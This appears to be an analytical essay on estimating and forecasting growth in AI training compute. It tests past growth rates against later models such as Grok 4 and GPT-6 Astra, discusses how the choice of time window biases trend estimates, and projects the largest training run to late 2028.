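Compute still grew fast after the 3.4-month doubling time ended. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, or 4.2× a year. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. Readers who took "slowdown" to mean that compute would soon matter much less would have been badly wrong.

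There were signs in 2022 that the rate was too high. The brief says that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, but it also says that compute had grown 600,000-fold, which over those 92 months is one doubling every 4.8 months. It also points out that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line gave for its release date. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* had estimated in 2021 that a training run large enough to return to the trend line would cost between \$0.2 billion and \$1.5 billion.

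Lohn and Musser tested some of their assumptions but kept the doubling time fixed, although it was the one that most needed testing. If the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, the run that costs as much as US GDP would come five months later, and if it doubled every two years, eleven months later. The conclusion looks very robust because the assumed growth is so fast. With a 3.4-month doubling time, even a tenfold error in prices or chip supply moves a date by only 11 months. An error in the doubling time matters far more. If the cost of the largest run started at GPT-3's cost, at the same prices, and doubled every 5.7 months, it would reach US GDP in late 2031, more than five years later.

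### Testing growth rates on later models

A retrodiction is a forecast of something that has already happened, made with a rate from earlier data. It is the most direct check on a growth rate. Epoch AI tried this in 2024, starting from GPT-3 and predicting the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The table repeats the calculation for more rates and adds Grok 4:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Dec 2023) | Grok 4 (Jul 2025) |
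|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | Notable models to June 2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4× | Low end of Epoch AI's 2024 summary | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5× | High end of the same summary | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9× | Frontier models to June 2020 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 11.5× | OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
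| | **Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute** | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra were in the data used to estimate the 4× and 5× rates, so the fact that those rates fit the two models well is not a real test. The two rates estimated from data up to June 2020 can be tested against GPT-4, which came later. One predicts less than half of GPT-4's actual compute, and the other predicts more than three times the actual amount.

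The confidence intervals didn't show which estimate to trust, because GPT-4 falls between the ranges they give for the largest model of March 2023. The 90% interval for notable models (2.7× to 3.8× a year) gives $5 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the interval for frontier models (5.9× to 8.0×) gives $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{26}$. The frontier interval also excludes 4.2× a year, Epoch AI's later estimate for the frontier since 2018. Epoch AI calls the projection from the notable and frontier rates "reasonably consistent" with the later models, which is fair only if a forecaster in 2020 would have used the whole range from 3× to 7×.

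Grok 4 is a test of the 4–5× summary because the data behind the summary end in May 2024. Projecting from GPT-3 at 4× a year comes close to Grok 4's training compute, while 5× a year gives a figure 2.4 times too high. Most of that error comes from the starting point. The fitted line for the running top ten rises 5.0× a year, and GPT-3 was about eight times above it, while Grok 4 was only three or four times above. Forecasting from one record-setting model means assuming that the next record will be just as far above the trend. Projecting at the same two rates from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known model in May 2024, gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶.

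This result supports the 4–5× summary, but the test is weak. After 19 months, forecasts at 4× and 5× differ by a factor of only 1.4, and they would take about five years to differ by a factor of 3. Epoch AI describes even its confident compute estimates as accurate only within a factor of 3. Growth of 6.9× a year would have given about $1.1 \times 10^{27}$, which is also within a factor of 3 of the estimate for Grok 4.

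Some entries in the data can't be used to test a trend. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and labels the estimate speculative. Part of its reasoning is that the model could be on a similar scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Because the estimate relies partly on a comparison with other large models, it isn't evidence that Anthropic's models kept up with them.

### GPT-6 Astra as a newer test

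The best-documented candidate after Grok 4 is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. No published FLOP estimate is available, but Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a chip count and a training time of 90 to 120 days. Suppose that the chips are NVIDIA GB200s, the type Infobae assumes for the next model. Each has a top speed of about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At a utilisation of 30% for the shorter run and 40% for the longer one, the total is

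$$10^5 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times (0.3 \text{ to } 0.4) \times (90 \text{ to } 120) \times 86{,}400 \approx 0.6 \text{ to } 1.0 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

If compute grew 4–5× a year from Grok 4, the largest training run of September 2026 would use 2.5 to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three to five times the estimate for OpenAI's Astra. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which is up to twice as fast, Astra could have reached 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still somewhat below the forecast.

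Astra is the first later model that counts against the 4–5× rate, but I wouldn't reject the rate on this evidence, because the chip count is rounded, the training time is uncertain and another company may have trained something larger. Infobae's cost estimate of \$0.5 billion to \$1 billion adds no support, since it is just the number of chips multiplied by the hours and a rental price.

Josh You of Epoch AI had expected something like this. In 2025 he told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP until 2027, because of a shortage of chips. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) A run of that size would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for its users and experiments.

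RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) tests growth estimates more cleanly by asking whether anyone will train a model with at least $10^{27}$ FLOP before June 2027. Training compute growing 4–5× a year from Grok 4 would have passed that threshold around the end of 2025. RAND set the threshold and the deadline in advance, so nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome, although secrecy about training runs may make the outcome hard to establish.

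### Showing how much the choices matter

An analyst who publishes a single slope leaves readers to guess how much it depends on the window. A grid of slopes by first and last year answers that directly. Here are the doubling times, in months, for the twelve systems from OpenAI's window:

| First year | To 2015 | To 2016 | To 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 2013 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
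| 2014 | 15 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Dropping any one system from the full list changed its doubling time only to between 2.9 and 3.7 months, while changing the years gives anything from 2.4 to 15 months. The two extremes arise because the windows that start in 2013 begin with DQN, which used very little compute, and the window from 2014 to 2015 has only four systems. In the first row, the drop from 5.7 to 3.7 months comes from three Google systems of late 2016, so that row alone doesn't show that growth was speeding up.

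Brant Liebmann and colleagues published a grid like this for global temperatures in 2010. Appell (2010) explains in *A Guide to Cherry-picking Temperature Data* that the value at 1980 and 60, for example, is the trend over the 60 years ending in 1980. Appell concludes that a suitable choice of years can usually produce any trend, but that only very selective choices hide the long-term warming. Grids of compute growth need to be read the same way. If short windows give very different growth rates but long ones give similar rates, the differences are probably noise. The growth rate may really have changed if the results also differ between long windows with different end years.

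The years are only one of the choices. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results, and a specification curve is a graph of those results sorted from lowest to highest. Epoch AI's 2024 article contains most of a small multiverse for frontier models, though it doesn't present the results that way:

| Growth per year | Selection rule | AlphaGo Master and Zero | Shape of the trend |
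|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | Top ten | Included | Kink |
| 3.7× | Z-value | Not stated | Straight line |
| 4.2× | Top ten | Excluded | Kink |
| 4.4× | Top ten | Included | Jump |
| 4.8× | Top ten | Excluded | Jump |
| 5.3× | Top ten | Included | Straight line |
| 5.3× | Top ten | Excluded | Straight line |

The median is 4.4×, but giving every result equal weight would be a mistake. Adding Epoch AI's 15 overlapping fits for other list sizes, from the top five to the top twenty, would raise the median to 5.3× without adding much information.

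The rows also cover different periods. A straight line gives average growth since 2010, while the fits with a kink or a jump give growth since about 2018. Only the latter, which run from 3.3× to 4.8×, estimate the recent rate. A multiverse is useful when all its versions are reasonable ways to estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, the spread of its results combines uncertainty with differences in what each version measures.

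### Choosing a window after seeing its slope

Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, shows how much the choice of years can mislead. It fits trend lines to land temperatures for 1973–1980, 1980–1988, 1988–1995, 1995–2001, 1998–2005 and 2002–2010. All six lines show cooling, even though temperatures rose rapidly over the full period.

Choosing among several windows can produce a misleading estimate even when the analyst is honest. Suppose that compute grows 4.2× a year and an analyst fits five separate windows, each with a standard error of 0.1 OOM per year. The steepest of five independent estimates is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, so the fastest window would typically show growth of about 5.5× a year, and the slowest about 3.2×. An analyst who reported only one of these could describe the same trend as a boom or a plateau. The interval reported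 with either slope would understate the uncertainty, because it doesn't account for the choice among five windows.

Trying overlapping windows produces a smaller error than trying the same number of separate ones, but there are many more overlapping windows to try. The best protection against this error is to choose the window for a reason that would still hold if the slope had come out differently. A new chip generation or the start of reliable data can be such a reason. An apparent change in the trend doesn't qualify unless the analyst uses one of the stricter tests for break dates found by searching the data.

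### Long windows against short ones

A long window gives a precise estimate of a growth rate that may be out of date. A short window gives a noisy estimate of the current one. Statisticians call this the bias–variance trade-off, because the expected squared error of an estimate is

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth for notable models has a standard error of about 0.03 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year when fitted to data since 2010, and about 0.27 when fitted to data since February 2022. The fit since 2010 is therefore the better guide to recent growth unless growth has changed by more than about 0.27 OOM per year, from 4.1× a year to below 2.2× or above 7.6×. Most people who quote the latest two years of data have a smaller change in mind.

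For a gradual change, the best length can be worked out. Suppose that the growth rate changes by $g$ OOM per year every year. A line through the last $T$ years gives the growth rate at the middle of the window, $T/2$ years ago, so its bias is $gT/2$. For frontier models, with about ten a year and a scatter of 0.7 OOM, the standard error is about $0.77/T^{1.5}$. The mean squared error is then

$$\left(\frac{gT}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{0.59}{T^3}$$

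Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$T = \left(\frac{3.5}{g^2}\right)^{1/5}$$

If growth slows from 5× to 4× a year over ten years, the best window is about eight years long. If the same slowdown takes three years, the best window is five years, and if it takes only one, the best window is just over three. Because the window length depends on a fifth root, an analyst who misjudges the speed of change by a factor of ten will pick a window that is wrong by a factor of only 2.5.

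In the middle case, the typical error is 0.27 OOM per year for a two-year window, 0.11 for a five-year window and 0.16 for a ten-year window. Two years is a worse choice than ten even though growth is changing quickly. This favours Epoch AI's choice of 2020 as a starting year over both 2010 and 2024. Because some models are related, the true standard errors are larger than this calculation assumes, which is a reason to use a slightly longer window.

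One compromise is to average the estimates from two periods. Suppose a fit for 2020–2023 gives growth of 5× a year with a standard error of 0.1, and a fit for 2024–2025 gives 2× with a standard error of 0.27. If the analyst weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the earlier one gets 88% of the weight. But this method assumes that the growth rate was the same in both periods, which is in doubt.

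The analyst can allow for a change in the growth rate by adding the change's expected variance to that of the earlier estimate. If growth rates typically change by about 0.1 OOM per year between such periods, the earlier variance becomes $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, the recent estimate gets about a fifth of the weight, and the weighted average is 4.1× a year. If they typically change by 0.3 OOM per year, the recent estimate gets more than half of the weight and the average falls to 2.9×. There have been too few such periods to tell which allowance is right. Stating the allowance at least lets readers see the disagreement, while picking one window amounts to giving the other a weight of zero.

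### An ordered procedure

The order matters here, because the early decisions should not depend on the later results.

1. State the question, including the quantity and the date. "How fast is AI compute growing?" could be about the largest run, a typical model or all the chips in the world.
2. Fix the population. Write down the rule for including systems, and decide how to treat game-playing programs and speculative estimates before fitting anything.
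3. Justify the window by something other than its slope. For a forecast, it should usually be at least as long as the period ahead.
4. Compare neighbouring windows by moving each end by a year or two.
5. Remove influential points, one at a time and then in related groups such as the Go programs.
6. Test the rate on held-out data, over the same length of time as the forecast. A rate that worked for 19 months hasn't passed a test for five years.
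7. Report a range that covers the reasonable results, and name the choice that affects it most.

A published estimate can be useful without passing every test. OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time describes the systems in its dataset, which ends in 2017, reasonably well. Applying the procedure would have given readers reason not to extend that estimate to 2026.

### The largest training run in two years

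Suppose we want to estimate how much compute the largest final training run will have used by November 2028. The relevant models are the largest from any developer, which in practice are language models. The window can start in 2020 because that is when language models caught up with the frontier, a reason that doesn't depend on how fast compute has grown since. For that window, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5× a year (4× to 6×).

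Starting earlier, in 2018, lowers the rate to about 4.2×. Removing the three largest models of 2025 lowers the fit since 2020 from 4.8× to 4.4×. Grok 4 agrees with 4–5×, and Astra, if the rough estimate is right, suggests less. A range of 3× to 5× is therefore more sensible than 5× alone. These are the forecasts for November 2028, taking $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Astra:

| Starting point | 3× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
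|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |

The starting point matters about as much as the growth rate. Planned data centres can help narrow the range because they don't depend on a fitted line. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At a third of their top speed, those chips would perform about $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in four months. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in four months.

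A longer run could use more compute, but Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months is uneconomic. Nine months at Hyperion would use about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Reaching the highest forecast in the table, $1.1 \times 10^{29}$, would take several such sites working together or much faster low-precision arithmetic. Developers also need chips to serve users and run experiments, so few will give a whole site to one run for that long.

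A reasonable forecast is therefore about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸. The lower end assumes that compute grows from Astra's level at roughly the rate of global chip sales. According to Infobae, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as Astra. That fits the middle of the range if the training run takes place in 2027, but Huang gave no date.

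Growth could also slow for a reason that doesn't appear in past data. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027 (2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 2.9×. Astra's reported training time is well short of nine months, so the limit may not matter by 2028, but it is a good reason not to assume 5× growth into the 2030s.

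### Whether growth has slowed since 2024

Compute used for final training runs can grow at a different rate from a developer's total compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. A slowdown in final training runs would therefore not mean that developers had less compute, since they could be using it for experiments and for serving users.

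For the largest final runs, it makes sense to compare growth before and after the end of 2023. Compute grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 4.3× a year from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4, so there was no sign of a slowdown up to July 2025. If Astra is the largest run since then, compute grew only 2.5× to 3.0× a year from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to September 2026, or up to 3.8× if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic.

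The apparent slowdown thus depends on a single model with a rough compute estimate. It is also within the normal variation between records. GPT-3 and Grok 4 differed by a factor of about 2.4 in how far they were above the trend line. A difference of that size between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Astra would make steady growth of 4.2× a year look like 3.0×. A fitted line can't yet show more reliably whether growth has slowed, because detecting a drop from 5× to 3× a year takes two to four years of well-documented models.

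Other evidence makes a slowdown somewhat more likely than the trend data alone would. The chip shortage that You described gave developers a reason to hold back, and they had a cheaper alternative in improving smaller models after pretraining. I think the largest runs have probably grown more slowly since mid-2025, but growth anywhere from 2.5× to 4.3× a year since the end of 2023 is consistent with what is known. Compute estimates for two or three more of 2026's largest models would narrow that range more than any further analysis of the old ones.
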